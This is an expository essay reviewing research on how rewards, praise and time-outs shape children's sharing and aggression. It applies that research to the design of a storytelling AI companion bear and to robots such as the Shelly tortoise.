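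Once a child had helped five times, the adult stopped giving cubes or thanks. She then dropped nine more things, while a musical toy with buttons and lights stood in the opposite corner as a temptation. The children who had received cubes helped 53% of the time, compared with 81% for those she had thanked and 89% for those she had ignored. The difference between the thanked and ignored children could have been due to chance, but the cube group helped reliably less than either. The cubes hadn't increased helping while the adult was still giving them, since all three groups had needed about six opportunities to help five times.

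Each group had only 12 children, all of them keen helpers. Another 18 had dropped out earlier because they clung to a parent, wandered about without helping or helped too seldom. Of the 36 children, 34 helped at least once after the rewards stopped, including ten of the 12 who had received cubes. Those ten still helped only about 64% of the time, so the two who stopped helping altogether do not account for the result.

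Zapata Ramírez (2024) repeated Warneken and Tomasello's procedure with four-year-olds and play money in *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, an undergraduate thesis from Medellín, Colombia. Its main finding is that no child who had received the money stopped helping. This is little evidence against the original experiment, in which hardly anyone stopped either. The number of times each child helped is harder to reconcile with Warneken and Tomasello's result. All 18 children in the money group helped on all nine occasions, whereas a drop as large as the original one would have left them helping on about five.

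But 28 of the 30 children in the other two groups also helped every time. With two adults in the room, these four-year-olds may have seen picking up a clothes peg as ordinary good manners. The play money may also have meant too little to them to become their reason for helping. So the thesis suggests that small rewards can leave easy, expected courtesies unchanged, but it provides little evidence about kindness that takes effort or sacrifice.

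A child who shares ends up with less. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, had 48 children play with a hand puppet that an experimenter operated. The child and the puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, which both needed to feed a "marble monster". The child got three marbles and the puppet got one. For three rounds, when the child shared a marble, the puppet made no comment, thanked the child enthusiastically, or gave the child a small gift, such as a balloon, that it had offered in advance.

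When the gifts and thanks ended, the children who had received gifts shared fewer marbles than either of the other groups. They were also less generous in games where they had never received gifts. In one, the experimenter handed three dice to the child and one to the puppet, and no child from the gift group gave a die away. In another, the child could divide six stickers with the puppet. Five of the 16 children in the gift group kept all six, compared with one of the 32 other children.

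The harm from the gifts therefore carried over to new tasks, while the benefit from the approval in Rushton and Teachman's bowling game did not. The two experiments differ in the children's ages, the rewards and the games, so they don't establish a general rule. They still give some reason to doubt that presents can make children generous across situations.

However, these children may have stopped sharing to retaliate against a stingy partner. The puppet had been giving presents, then announced that there would be no more, although the box was visibly full. Ulber and colleagues tested this explanation with 48 new children. This time an adult gave out the gifts and the praise, and the puppet never gave or refused anything, so the children had no reason to retaliate against it.

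The effect partly remained. In the marble game, the gift group still shared less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant on its own. In the dice game, the effect remained. With the stickers, all the groups gave away similar numbers, but children in the gift group needed an average of nearly three prompts from the puppet before they gave any, compared with about one for the others. The adult who had provided the presents was back in the room by then, and Ulber and colleagues suspect that some of the children gave stickers in the hope of another present. Reciprocity toward the puppet may explain some of the drop in the first study, especially with the stickers, but it can't explain the result in the dice game.

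### Why rewards might weaken kindness

One explanation comes from self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed around 1970. Bem thought that people often work out their own motives by looking at what they do and in what circumstances, much as an onlooker would. A girl who gets a story every time she gives her brother a turn has an obvious reason for sharing, and may conclude that she does it for the stories, which leaves her without a reason once they stop. Warneken and Tomasello recognise that this seems a lot of reasoning for a child of 20 months, and suggest more simply that the offer of a reward may turn helping into a mere means of getting something better.

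In self-determination theory, Deci and Ryan emphasize whether a child feels controlled. A reward offered as an incentive feels like pressure and undermines her sense of acting willingly. But she can also take the same reward as a sign that she did well, which should strengthen her motivation. The outcome depends on which impression is stronger, so tone and wording should matter a great deal. On Bem's account they matter less, as long as the reward is conspicuous enough to look like the reason for her behavior.

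Behaviourists offer a third explanation. Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, argue that ordinary conditioning accounts for both the good and the bad effects of reward. The toddlers in the cube group helped far less than those who had never had a reward. Extinction alone doesn't explain this, because it should only bring children back to the level of those never rewarded. A behaviourist could add that missing an expected cube is unpleasant, and that children come to associate this feeling with helping.

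If disappointment were the cause, the effect should wear off. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) tested this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They grouped the studies of children by when researchers had measured interest: straight after the reward ended, a few days later, or at least a week later. Rewards reduced interest by about the same amount at all three points, and if anything slightly more after a week, which is evidence against passing disappointment as the cause. However, most of this research concerns puzzles, games and drawing rather than helping, and nobody followed Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers for a week.

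These explanations imply much the same conditions for a reward to weaken a child's motivation to help or share. The child must expect the reward while she is acting, and she must have been fairly willing to act without it. For sharing, the second condition is often met early in life. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves*, observed that toddlers looked happier after giving than after receiving, and happier when they did the sharing than when they watched it. A reward could weaken the motivation of a child who already enjoys giving, but both Warneken and Tomasello and Ulber and colleagues accept that it might help a reluctant or very shy child get started.

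Upbringing may also matter. Zapata Ramírez describes a 1989 experiment by Richard Fabes and colleagues in which schoolchildren sorted coloured paper for sick children in hospital. At first, some of them did it for a reward. When the reward ended, helping fell mainly among the children whose mothers approved of using rewards. Children whose mothers disliked rewards sorted similar amounts whether or not they had received one. Perhaps children who are used to being rewarded learn to look for a reward. A toy that gives rewards every day would add to that experience, whatever the parents think of them.

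The bear's policy meets the first condition almost by design. The first story after a five-year-old shares a crayon would be a surprise, like the certificates that did no harm to drawing. But because the bear follows a fixed rule, she will expect the story within a few days, even if nobody has promised it.

### The dispute over how common the harm is

In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce started a long argument with a meta-analysis of about 100 studies. They concluded that rewards do not, on the whole, reduce people's interest in an activity, and that teachers had no reason to resist using incentives. When several critics objected, Cameron and Pierce replied in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (1996) that they had found harm only under a very limited set of conditions that are easy to avoid.

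Deci and colleagues then did the analysis again with 128 experiments. They measured each effect with a statistic called Cohen's d, the difference between the average of the rewarded group and the average of the unrewarded group, divided by the spread of scores within the groups:

d = (M<sub>reward</sub> − M<sub>no reward</sub>) / SD

A negative d means that people who had received a reward later chose the activity less. For tangible rewards, such as money, prizes and trophies, d was −0.34 overall. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had been given such a reward ended up less interested than about 63% of those who hadn't. The average hides large differences between kinds of reward:

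| Reward | Effect on later free choice (d) |
|---|---|
| Praise, college students | +0.43 |
| Praise, children | +0.11 (could be zero) |
| Tangible, as a surprise | +0.01 (could be zero) |
| Tangible and expected, for taking part (children) | −0.43 |
| Tangible and expected, for finishing the task | −0.44 |
| Tangible and expected, for doing well, when some people got less than the full reward | −0.88 |

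Much of the disagreement comes from which results each side counted. Cameron and Pierce combined dull tasks with interesting ones, and rewards can't reduce interest that people don't have. In the experiments that used both kinds of task, Deci and colleagues found a large drop in free choice for the interesting task (−0.68) and none for the dull one. They also objected that Cameron and Pierce had included measurements from periods when the reward was still available, and had excluded about 20% of the results as outliers, compared with 4% in their own analysis. These are good reasons to prefer the later analysis on what happens to interest after a reward ends. Its evidence is weaker when interest is measured by self-report, since the effect of tangible rewards shrank to −0.07 when researchers asked people how interesting they found the activity instead of watching what they chose.

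Neither camp persuaded the other. When Cameron responded with another meta-analysis, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, complained that it was her group's fourth and seemed to repeat the errors of the first three. Later research has added limits but hasn't settled the matter. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural therapy for autism, cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities that found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. It also cites syntheses in which both incentives and people's own interest contributed to performance.

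But the two sides disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that an expected, tangible reward for something enjoyable can reduce the wish to do it later. Cameron's side considers those conditions rare and avoidable, while Deci's considers them everyday practice. *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, an AFT column for American teachers, cites a survey in which 70% of young adults remembered primary-school teachers using sweets as a reward. A toy that tells a story whenever a girl shares creates those conditions each time, however rare they are elsewhere.

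It is less certain how far a story counts as a tangible reward. A story isn't an object, but neither is the jingle that made the cubes valuable. Like the cubes, a story is something the child wants for reasons unrelated to the person she helped.

### Praise for the act and praise for the child

Praise has a better record than rewards. It neither reduced nor increased later helping in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, or sharing in either of Ulber and colleagues' studies. In the marble game, this may be because most of the children who received no praise shared anyway, which left little room for improvement. The meta-analysis found an average benefit of praise for children, but that estimate came from only seven studies and the true benefit may be zero.

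Praise can be harmful, depending on how it is given. In five experiments that Deci and colleagues analysed separately, praise that gave people information about how they had done raised their later interest (0.66), while praise that pressured them lowered it (−0.44). Saying "Your brother can finish his picture now" lets a girl know what her sharing achieved, while "Good girl, that's what I want you to do every time" sounds much more like an attempt to control her.

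The content of praise matters too. In 1980, Joan Grusec and Erica Redler got children to give some of their winnings from a game to poor children, then praised them in one of two ways. They told some children that giving was a nice and helpful thing to do, and told others that they were the kind of person who likes to help whenever they can. The second kind, dispositional praise, credits a good act to the child's character.

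Praising the act and praising the child's character both increased giving in the same game. Among children of about eight, praise for character also led to other kindnesses on later occasions, while praise for the act did so much less. Praise for character had no such effect on five-year-olds, and both kinds carried over for ten-year-olds. The usual explanation is that eight-year-olds are just beginning to think of themselves as having lasting traits, so a remark about their character can influence how they behave. On this account, younger children don't yet think of themselves that way, and older ones can draw conclusions about their character without being told.

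Telling children that they have a good trait can change their behavior even before they have shown it. In 1975 Richard Miller and colleagues had one class of ten- and eleven-year-olds in Chicago hear repeatedly that they were tidy, and another class hear that they ought to be. The class that heard it was tidy littered less, and still did so two weeks after the messages stopped, when the other class had mostly returned to its earlier behavior. Miller and colleagues assigned whole classes to each message, so differences between classes or teachers could have affected the result. Still, the finding fits the one about eight-year-olds, because in both cases children seem to act in line with what they have heard about themselves.

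A 1999 study by Melissa Kamins and Carol Dweck gives a reason for caution about having the bear tell the girl that she is a kind person. Five- and six-year-olds acted out scenes with dolls in which they completed a task and a teacher praised them. The teacher praised some children for themselves ("You're a good girl") and others for their effort or for finding a good way to do the task, which psychologists call process praise. Then the children acted out scenes in which they made a mistake. Those who had been praised for themselves rated themselves lower, felt worse and were less inclined to try again, apparently because they had come to judge whether they were good by whether they succeeded.

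Kamins and Dweck's findings don't contradict Grusec and Redler's, because Grusec and Redler measured whether children went on giving after a success, while Kamins and Dweck looked at what happened after a failure. More recent experiments have found both effects with helping itself. Christopher Bryan, Allison Master and Gregory Walton reported in 2014 that children aged three to six helped more when an adult talked about "being a helper" rather than "helping". Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues later had four- and five-year-olds run into difficulties while trying to help, such as spilling things. Afterwards, children whom an adult had asked to "be helpers" were less willing to help than those who had simply been asked to help.

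A five-year-old with a little brother will fail to share fairly often. If the bear has spent weeks telling her that she is a kind girl, she may take a fight over the gold crayon as evidence that the bear was wrong about her. The main evidence that character praise spreads to new situations comes from older children. At her age, it is safer for the bear to praise what she did and say how it helped her brother. A company that sells the same bear to eight-year-olds might reasonably choose character praise, though the bear would still need a way to respond when a child has been unkind.

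### Praise from a robot

In all of these experiments a person gave the praise, sometimes through a puppet or a doll. Ishibashi, Shinya and colleagues (2026) studied praise from a robot in *Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence*. They gave toddlers aged 18 to 24 months a toy with discs to stack on a rod, and blocked the discs with sponge or a rubber band so that they would not go on. Each child spent two minutes with the toy while being praised and two minutes without praise. Of the 58 toddlers in the final sample, 30 were praised by CommU, a child-shaped robot about 30 centimetres tall, and 28 by a person.

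Children spent an average of 32.2 seconds trying to stack or free the discs when the robot praised them and 26.3 seconds when it didn't. With the person, the averages were 24.9 and 21.0 seconds. Praise seemed to add four to six seconds out of 120, but individual children varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 27 seconds in the robot group.

The statistics are correspondingly weak. When the researchers treated robot and human praise as having the same effect, they estimated a gain of 5.1 seconds, and the range compatible with the data ran from 0.2 to 10 seconds (p = 0.04). When they allowed the two to differ, the estimate for the robot alone was 6.2 seconds, but the range included zero (p = 0.07). They found no sign that the robot's praise worked less well than the person's, but with so few children, they could easily have missed a difference larger than the effect itself.

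Ishibashi and colleagues' robot praised toddlers every ten seconds, whatever they were doing. A toddler looking at the ceiling was as likely to hear "you're working hard" as one working on a disc, so ΔP, the measure of contingency, was zero. The researchers chose this schedule because a toddler who never touched the discs would otherwise have received no praise. They therefore tested whether steady encouragement keeps toddlers at a task. They could not test whether a robot's praise reinforces the behaviour that earns it, and a larger sample would not solve this problem.

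Even the encouragement may have had little to do with what the robot said. The experiment had no condition in which the robot spoke nonsense in the same cheerful voice, so its talking might just have kept the children alert. Ishibashi and colleagues point this out and suggest such a comparison. They also cite an earlier experiment in which children aged four to six spent longer learning English when two robots praised them than when one did. This is some evidence that robot praise keeps older children going too, but they may have stayed longer because two robots are more entertaining than one.

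In the human group, toddlers who looked at the adult more also tried for longer, with correlations of 0.58 with praise and 0.71 without it. In the robot group, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.35, and neither was statistically significant. Perhaps the children looked at the person for support with the toy and at the robot because it was a robot. The difference between the groups' correlations was not significant either, so these results only hint at a difference between robots and people that another study could test.

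### Thanks or tokens

The bear's "that was kind" might affect a child the way a person's thanks do, or the way a reward does, such as a cube for the jingle machine. A child who is thanked learns that her help mattered to somebody. In Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, the woman who thanked the children was the one who needed the pen. The bear doesn't benefit when a girl lends her brother a crayon, so it can't thank her in that sense. But the adult who praised the children in Ulber and colleagues' second study didn't benefit either, and those children kept sharing. Evidently, an onlooker can praise children without causing the harm that presents do.

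The onlooker in that study, however, knew what had happened. Praise can inform a child only if it matches what she did, and a bear that misses the crayon changing hands, or congratulates the wrong child, soon becomes a poor source of information. She may still like hearing a pleasant voice say her name enough to work for it, but the praise would then be closer to a token than to thanks.

The story is a more immediate problem. A cube was worth having because it could be used to make a noise. Similarly, if three minutes of story always follow one sentence of praise, the child will come to hear the praise as a signal that the story is about to start, whatever the words say about kindness. The praise itself might not affect toddlers much, since *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) points out that they, unlike preschoolers and adults, help whether or not the recipient thanks them or anyone is watching.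 By five, a girl probably cares more about approval, so the bear's words have more influence on her and it matters more what she takes them to mean.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. One group of children would get praise and a story from the bear for sharing. A second would get only the praise, a third would get stories at random times, and a fourth would have a bear that did not respond to sharing. Researchers would then remove the bears and count how often the children shared with a brother, a sister or a friend over the following month. If only the first group shared less than the fourth, the cause would be the use of the story as a reward. If the group with praise alone also shared less, then praise from a machine would discourage sharing as a material reward can, even though praise from a person usually does not. Until the answer is known, a company could have its bear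 tell the story at bedtime, whether or not anyone had shared.

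## What children learn when a machine stops responding

Under its reward policy, the bear also goes silent for two minutes after an insult and five minutes after a blow. The closest published test of such a rule is a 2018 South Korean study of a robot tortoise that stopped playing when children hit it.

### The tortoise that hid

A team from Naver Labs, KAIST and Seoul National University built Shelly, a robot tortoise, for places such as kindergartens and amusement parks. Five to seven children can play with it at once. When they pet it, its shell lights up and its head and limbs wiggle. When somebody hits, kicks or lifts it, the lights go out, the head and limbs retract, and Shelly stops responding for a fixed time.

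IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tortoise Helps Kids to Learn That Robot Abuse Is a Bad Thing* describes what happened when researchers varied how long Shelly, the robotic tortoise, hid after children abused it. Before play began, they told the children that Shelly would get scared and hide for a little while if they abused it. Hiding for 14 seconds significantly reduced the abuse, compared with a Shelly that never hid, so in operant terms it was a punishment. Hiding for seven seconds was a reinforcer, increasing the abuse because the children found the hiding itself rewarding. When Shelly hid for 28 seconds, the children got bored and left.

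The team published its results in two short conference papers. In *Designing Shelly, a Robot Capable of Assessing and Restraining Children's Robot Abusing*, Ku, Choi and colleagues (2018) conclude that suspending all interaction for an appropriate time reduces abuse and keeps children engaged. *Shelly, a Tortoise-Like Robot for One-to-Many Interaction with Children* (2018) reports field tests of two prototypes. The abstracts and IEEE Spectrum's coverage don't give the number of children or the rate of hitting, so it is hard to judge how large or reliable the differences were.

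The setting also makes the result harder to interpret. Jason Choi of Naver Labs told IEEE Spectrum that the team ran several tests in the same place, and that some children came back and introduced Shelly to newcomers as a tortoise "that you shouldn't hit but pet". When one child's blow stopped the game for everybody, the others complained, and they eventually restrained the child if the hitting continued. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from pressure from playmates. A girl alone in her bedroom with a bear would not face that pressure, unless her brother was listening to the story and objected.

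Choi also said that the team had not checked whether the children treated other robots better afterwards, although he believed they had learned to. American Scientist's *Child-Robot Interaction* (2020) goes further and suggests that robots like Shelly could contribute to children's moral development. The reported results cover only how children treated Shelly during play, so they measure only compliance.

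### Why seven seconds might fail and 14 succeed

A small model can make sense of the three results. Suppose a child gets *v* points of fun from each second of ordinary play, and *F* points from watching the tortoise hide. If it hides for *T* seconds, a blow costs the child

net cost = *vT* − *F*

for as long as the child stays. Let *W* be the longest the child will wait before walking off. The numbers below are invented: *v* is 1 point a second, *F* is 10 points, and *W* is 20 seconds.

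| Hiding time | Play lost | Fun of the hiding | Net cost of a blow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 7 | 10 | −3 | The child gains by hitting and does it more |
| 14 seconds | 14 | 10 | 4 | The child loses by hitting and does it less |
| 28 seconds | 20, then the child leaves | 10 | 10 | The hitting stops, and so does the play |

With these numbers, hiding works if it lasts more than 10 seconds (*F* divided by *v*) and less than 20. A model with three adjustable numbers can easily fit three results, so the fit isn't evidence that the model is right. The model is useful for showing what else might matter besides the length of the pause.

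Children probably find a robot tortoise pulling in its head less funny the thirtieth time than the first. If the fun drops from 10 points to 5, a seven-second pause leaves the child 2 points worse off overall and begins to work. The seven-second version might therefore have looked better after a month in a kindergarten than it did in a field test.

The quality of the play matters just as much. If the tortoise becomes boring, so that each second of play is worth only half a point, 14 seconds of hiding takes away 7 points of play and gives 10 points of fun, so the child again gains by hitting. Jay Solnick, Arnold Rincover and Christa Peterson found something similar with people in 1977. Time-out reduced the misbehaviour of a 16-year-old boy with an intellectual disability only when the surroundings he was losing offered plenty to do. With a six-year-old autistic girl, time-out made tantrums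 more frequent, apparently because it gave her a chance to make the repetitive movements she enjoyed.

The bear's five-minute silence looks far too long on this model. A girl who walks off after 20 seconds doesn't experience the rest unless she comes back early and finds the bear still silent. Whether her leaving is a failure depends on whose purpose the bear serves. It plainly would be for an amusement-park robot, but a parent may be happy if the girl gives up on the bear and goes to find her brother.

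### Robots that warn, flee or get angry

Robots that protest have been less effective than Shelly at stopping abuse. In a shopping complex in Osaka, Dražen Brščić and colleagues sent out a robot that politely asked people to step aside when they blocked its path. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that groups of unsupervised children ignored the requests, and that some hit and kicked the robot. One child called it an idiot eight times. Warning sounds also did little to stop abuse of AROUND, a Naver Labs service robot. Choi thinks such reactions make children curious to see more. In the model, a child loses no play when a robot complains and carries on, so the child gets the fun of the reaction without giving anything up.

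Brščić's team then programmed the robot to avoid abuse by estimating the risk from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was, and whether the people nearby were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a crowd or a tall person. Choi lists escape among the methods that don't work, but *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda, 2024) reports that it did reduce abuse, though it interrupted the robot's work. Timing may explain the disagreement, because children can chase a robot that runs away after they hit it but get no reaction to enjoy if it leaves beforehand. Either way, they learn little about hitting, since the nearby adult is protecting the robot.

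Nishiwaki and colleagues instead tested a robot that acted angry. Twenty-three children aged seven to nine each met a patrolling robot four times, and it wore a different hat and name tag each time so that it would seem like a different robot. A student showed the child how to block its path, then moved to a corner and left the child free to continue. One version of the robot only repeated its request to move. The other three acted gradually angrier if the child stayed in the way. The furious version shouted and swung its arm, the quiet one looked down and spoke in a low voice, and the scolding one lectured.

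Only the furious robot was blocked clearly less often than the calm one, an average of 2.91 times compared with 4.65, a drop of roughly half a standard deviation. The total time children spent blocking it did not fall reliably. In interviews, 13 of the 23 children expressed curiosity or amusement at the robots' behaviour, and one said it was scary but they had wanted to hear what it would say. Nine described the furious robot as scary, and Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that fear was why children blocked it less often, though they did not measure this directly.

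The scolding robot's failure doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the researchers deliberately made its language a little too hard for a child so that it would seem intelligent. Its explanation, that a bullied person almost always finds bullying unpleasant, resembled Hoffman's induction. We also can't learn much about silence from the quiet robot, because it kept speaking. It is also unclear how many of the children would have obstructed a robot if an adult hadn't first invited them to.

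### Four kinds of silence

If a parent in the next room heard the girl call her bear stupid and heard no answer from the bear, the parent could not tell which of four things had happened.

| Response | What the bear does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the act | Carries on with the story as if she had said nothing | There is nothing to end |
| Time-out | Says "No story for one minute, because of the hitting", then stops | The clock |
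| Withdrawal of affection | Turns cold, or says it doesn't want to be her friend now | Her apology or better behaviour |
| Unexplained silence | Stops without giving a reason | She can't tell |

The bear's designer sees its written policy as a time-out, since the silence ends after a set time. But the bear never announces the rule, so the girl doesn't know why it has gone silent. Shelly's designers avoided this by telling children the rule in advance, though they described the pause as fear.

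### Ignoring and time-out in families

Ignoring bad behavior works best when attention was the reward, as it was when the girl insulted the bear to hear it giggle. It is less likely to stop hitting, because children may enjoy the blow itself. Choi saw children hitting Shelly's shell together for fun.

In a 1981 experiment by Mark Roberts and colleagues with 32 mothers and their disobedient young children, teaching the mothers to use time-out made the children more obedient, but teaching them to attend to good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour did not. Ignoring can also make bad behaviour worse at first, as the child tries harder to get the missing reaction. In 1995, Dorothea Lerman and Brian Iwata looked for this initial worsening in 113 sets of records, mostly from people with developmental disabilities. They found it in 36% of cases where extinction (no longer rewarding a behaviour) was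 the only treatment, but in 12% where therapists combined it with something else, such as rewarding a better behaviour.

Time-out is short for "time out from positive reinforcement", and it doesn't require sending a child away. Richard Foxx and Steven Shapiro showed this in 1978 with five boys in a special-education class. Each boy wore a ribbon that entitled him to praise and treats. When he misbehaved, the teacher took the ribbon off, then ignored him and kept him out of activities for three minutes. The boys had been misbehaving 42% of the time. Treats and praise alone cut this to 32%, and adding the time-out cut it to 6%. A toy bear that pauses its story is more like this kind of time-out than like making a child sit in the corner.

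Most evidence from ordinary families comes from parenting programmes. In 2008 Jennifer Kaminski and colleagues compared 77 evaluations of such programmes and found that effects tended to be larger when programmes taught time-out, and also when parents practised with their own children and learned to enjoy playing with them. One well-known programme, parent–child interaction therapy, teaches child-led play first and time-out later. Rae Thomas and colleagues pooled 23 studies of it in 2017 and found that disruptive behaviour was 0.87 standard deviations lower than in comparison groups. That large effect is for the whole programme, in which parents spend weeks improving their relationship with the child before they start using time-out.

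Parents can also enforce a longer pause than Shelly can. In 1978, Rex Forehand and colleagues compared time-outs of ten seconds, one minute and four minutes, and found that the longest reduced disobedience most. Shelly can't stop children from leaving, but a parent can keep a child on a chair for four minutes, which raises *W* in the model. The bear can't make a child stay either, so its designers shouldn't copy the usual advice on time-outs, which is often one minute for each year of a child's age.

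### The case against time-out

Alfie Kohn, an American writer on education, argues that time-out is a form of love withdrawal. He says the child experiences the parent's absence, whatever the theory behind it. Psychiatrist Daniel Siegel and psychotherapist Tina Payne Bryson argued in *Time* magazine in 2014 that time-outs isolate children just when they need help with their feelings, and teach them that they will be alone when they make a mistake. They also cited brain imaging to compare the pain of rejection to physical pain.

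Clinical researchers objected that time-out in tested programmes is brief and calm, follows a warning, and ends with a return to warm attention. Siegel and Bryson later said that they were criticising harsh or inappropriate use. Mark Dadds and Lucy Tully argued in 2019 that a well-run time-out can even support a child's sense of security, because the child learns that conflict has limits and that the relationship resumes afterwards. Rachel Knight and colleagues studied data on nearly 1,400 American families and found that children who had been given time-outs at about age three, according to their parents, had no more emotional or behavioural problems later in childhood than other children.

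Knight's study can't prove that time-out is harmless, since parents chose whether to use it and reported on it themselves, but it does make severe, widespread damage unlikely. On the evidence so far, the critics are wrong about time-out as the programmes teach it, but they may be right about many of the time-outs that tired parents give. Their objection also applies rather well to the bear, which stays unresponsive until the set time is up, even if the child is sobbing, while a parent could notice and change course.

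Time-out trials mostly measure disobedience and aggression, so they show that brief pauses can get children to comply. They provide much less evidence that children come to care about whoever they hit. Parents in these programmes can explain the harm at another time, and designers might do the same by having a toy talk about hitting after the pause, when the child is calmer.

### When affection is at stake

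*UTM study reveals new insights on impact of disciplining children*, from the University of Toronto Mississauga, describes a study comparing love withdrawal with power assertion, expressions of disappointment and induction at three ages in childhood. Induction was related to prosocial behaviour at all three ages.

Hoffman had found love withdrawal a poor predictor of conscience before his 1975 study. In 1967 he and Herbert Saltzstein questioned 444 American children of about 12 and their parents, and measured the children's guilt, moral judgement and consideration for others. Love withdrawal had few consistent links with any of these. Hoffman later suggested that a child needs to feel some pressure before attending to a parent at all, but that too much anxiety about losing the parent's love draws attention away from the person the child has hurt. If he is right, a bear that turns cold after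 the girl pushes her brother would draw her attention to the bear and away from her brother.

Nishiwaki and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jorge Gallego Pérez and others in which love withdrawal by a robot showed potential for countering children's abuse of it. This is compatible with Hoffman's results, since a child can stop hitting a robot to win back its friendship without becoming concerned about hitting in general.

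Conditional regard means giving a child more affection for meeting a standard and less for failing to, so it covers the bear's praise as well as its silences. In 2004, Avi Assor, Guy Roth and Edward Deci asked Israeli college students how far their parents' affection had depended on their controlling their emotions, helping others, or doing well in school and sport. Students who reported more conditional regard tended to behave as their parents wanted, but to feel compelled to. They also described short-lived satisfaction after success, shame after failure, and resentment towards their parents. Ryan and Deci call this introjection, and helping others was one of the areas where it appeared.

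A 2009 study by Roth and colleagues looked separately at two forms of conditional regard, giving extra affection and withdrawing it, in samples of 169 and 156 Israeli ninth-graders. Teenagers whose parents withdrew affection after failure tended to resent them, had more trouble managing negative emotions and were less engaged with schoolwork. Those whose parents gave extra affection for success felt an inner compulsion, suppressed their emotions and concentrated on grades. Teenagers whose parents gave reasons and acknowledged their point of view reported more sense of choice and more interest in the work. By this account, removing the bear's silences would not be enough if its warmth still depended on her sharing.

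But neither study can show that conditional regard caused these feelings. Unhappy students may remember their parents as colder than they were, and a difficult child may cause a parent to become colder. The 2009 study reduced the first problem by using teachers' reports on schoolwork. Both studies also concerned affection from parents, and their participants were much older than five. A girl whose mother loves her whatever she does can probably cope with a toy bear that sometimes stops responding. The risk seems greater for a lonely child who regards the bear as her best friend, though no study has compared these two kinds of children.

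### Silence without a reason

The best-known experiments on unexplained silence involve babies. In 1978, Edward Tronick and colleagues asked mothers to play with their infants, then look at them with a blank, unresponsive face for a few minutes. The babies smiled and reached to restart the game, and when this failed, many turned away, looking unhappy. Later studies have repeatedly found the same pattern. A five-year-old has far more ways to make sense of a pause than a baby does, and her relationship with a toy bear differs from a baby's relationship with its mother, so the result shows only how early people notice that a partner has stopped responding.

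Adults also mind being left out by a machine. In 2004 Lisa Zadro and colleagues had people play a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Those who knew a computer controlled the other players reported about as much loss of belonging and self-esteem as those who thought they were playing with people. If that also holds for children, telling the girl that her bear is a program won't fully protect her from feeling shut out.

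A toy can also go quiet for reasons unrelated to the child's behaviour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bear detects four of the girl's five insults in a week and loses its internet connection 12 times. Three-quarters of the 16 silences she experiences would then have nothing to do with what she did. Even if the designer never meant the bear to withhold anything, it would seem to reject her at random. An inexpensive light or spoken message that distinguishes a lost connection from a deliberate pause would remove much of the ambiguity.

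### What the child might conclude

When the bear pauses after the girl hits it, she might learn that hitting hurts, that hitting ends the fun, or that she must earn the bear's affection. If she learns that hitting hurts, she should be gentler with anything she thinks can feel, including her brother. If she learns that hitting ends the fun, she has no reason to spare a doll that can't stop playing. If she thinks she must earn the bear's affection, she may apologise repeatedly, ask whether it still likes her, and become anxious when the battery runs down.

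Shelly's display suggested pain or fear, and the researchers told children that the tortoise would be scared. If children were responding mainly out of concern for a frightened animal, seven seconds of hiding should have reduced the hitting somewhat. Instead, it increased the hitting, and only a longer interruption to play reduced it. So children probably learned mainly that hitting ends the fun. A longer hide may also have made the tortoise seem more frightened, but that would not explain why the shorter one encouraged hitting.

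Children who abused a robot in Osaka give further reason to doubt that a display of pain is enough. In interviews with researchers, 74% of them described the robot as human-like and half believed that what they did was stressful or painful for it, according to IEEE Spectrum. A child can know that hitting hurts without caring about it, and a robot that cringes may teach only that hitting hurts.

The girl's conclusion will also depend on what adults tell her. Choi noticed that most two- to four-year-olds who beat Shelly did not seem to know it was wrong until their parents told them. A parent can explain that we don't hit because it hurts people, and that the bear stops responding because hitting might break it. Without that help, the girl has to work out from the bear's silence alone why she shouldn't hit.

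### Should companions impose time-outs?

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, propose that companions respond to abuse with graduated consequences, such as temporary time-outs after abusive exchanges and a noticeable drop in engagement if the user makes no attempt to repair the relationship. They worry that a companion that tolerates insults indefinitely lets people practise talking harshly, which might spread to their dealings with other people. They call their causal claims speculative. They also write about users in general and did not test the idea on children.

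Of the two suggestions, the time-out has some support from Shelly and a good deal from parenting research, provided that it is short, the child knows the rule, and the play is worth returning to. The other, a companion that stays distant until the user makes amends, withdraws affection. It would also reinforce hasty apologies in a five-year-old, which the bear's fixed silences were meant to avoid. An adult may be able to treat the same response as a reminder about manners, so the suggestion could be reasonable for adults but wrong for young children.

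Knox and colleagues also advise against having companions express fear or suffering unless a clear benefit outweighs the harm, since users may come to feel responsible for protecting them. Shelly's frightened retreat seems to conflict with this advice. A toy can follow both recommendations by pausing without pretending to be upset. The bear could say "I stop when there's hitting. The story comes back in 15 seconds," and then resume in the same friendly voice. The 15 seconds are only a starting point taken from Shelly's use in a crowd, and a designer would have to test the length with children at home.

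An even-tempered bear can be firm about the story without becoming less friendly to the girl, as parents in the tested programmes learn to do. Knox and colleagues warn that a companion that is always amiable may leave people less able to tolerate friction with others, but having a game stopped is enough friction for most five-year-olds.

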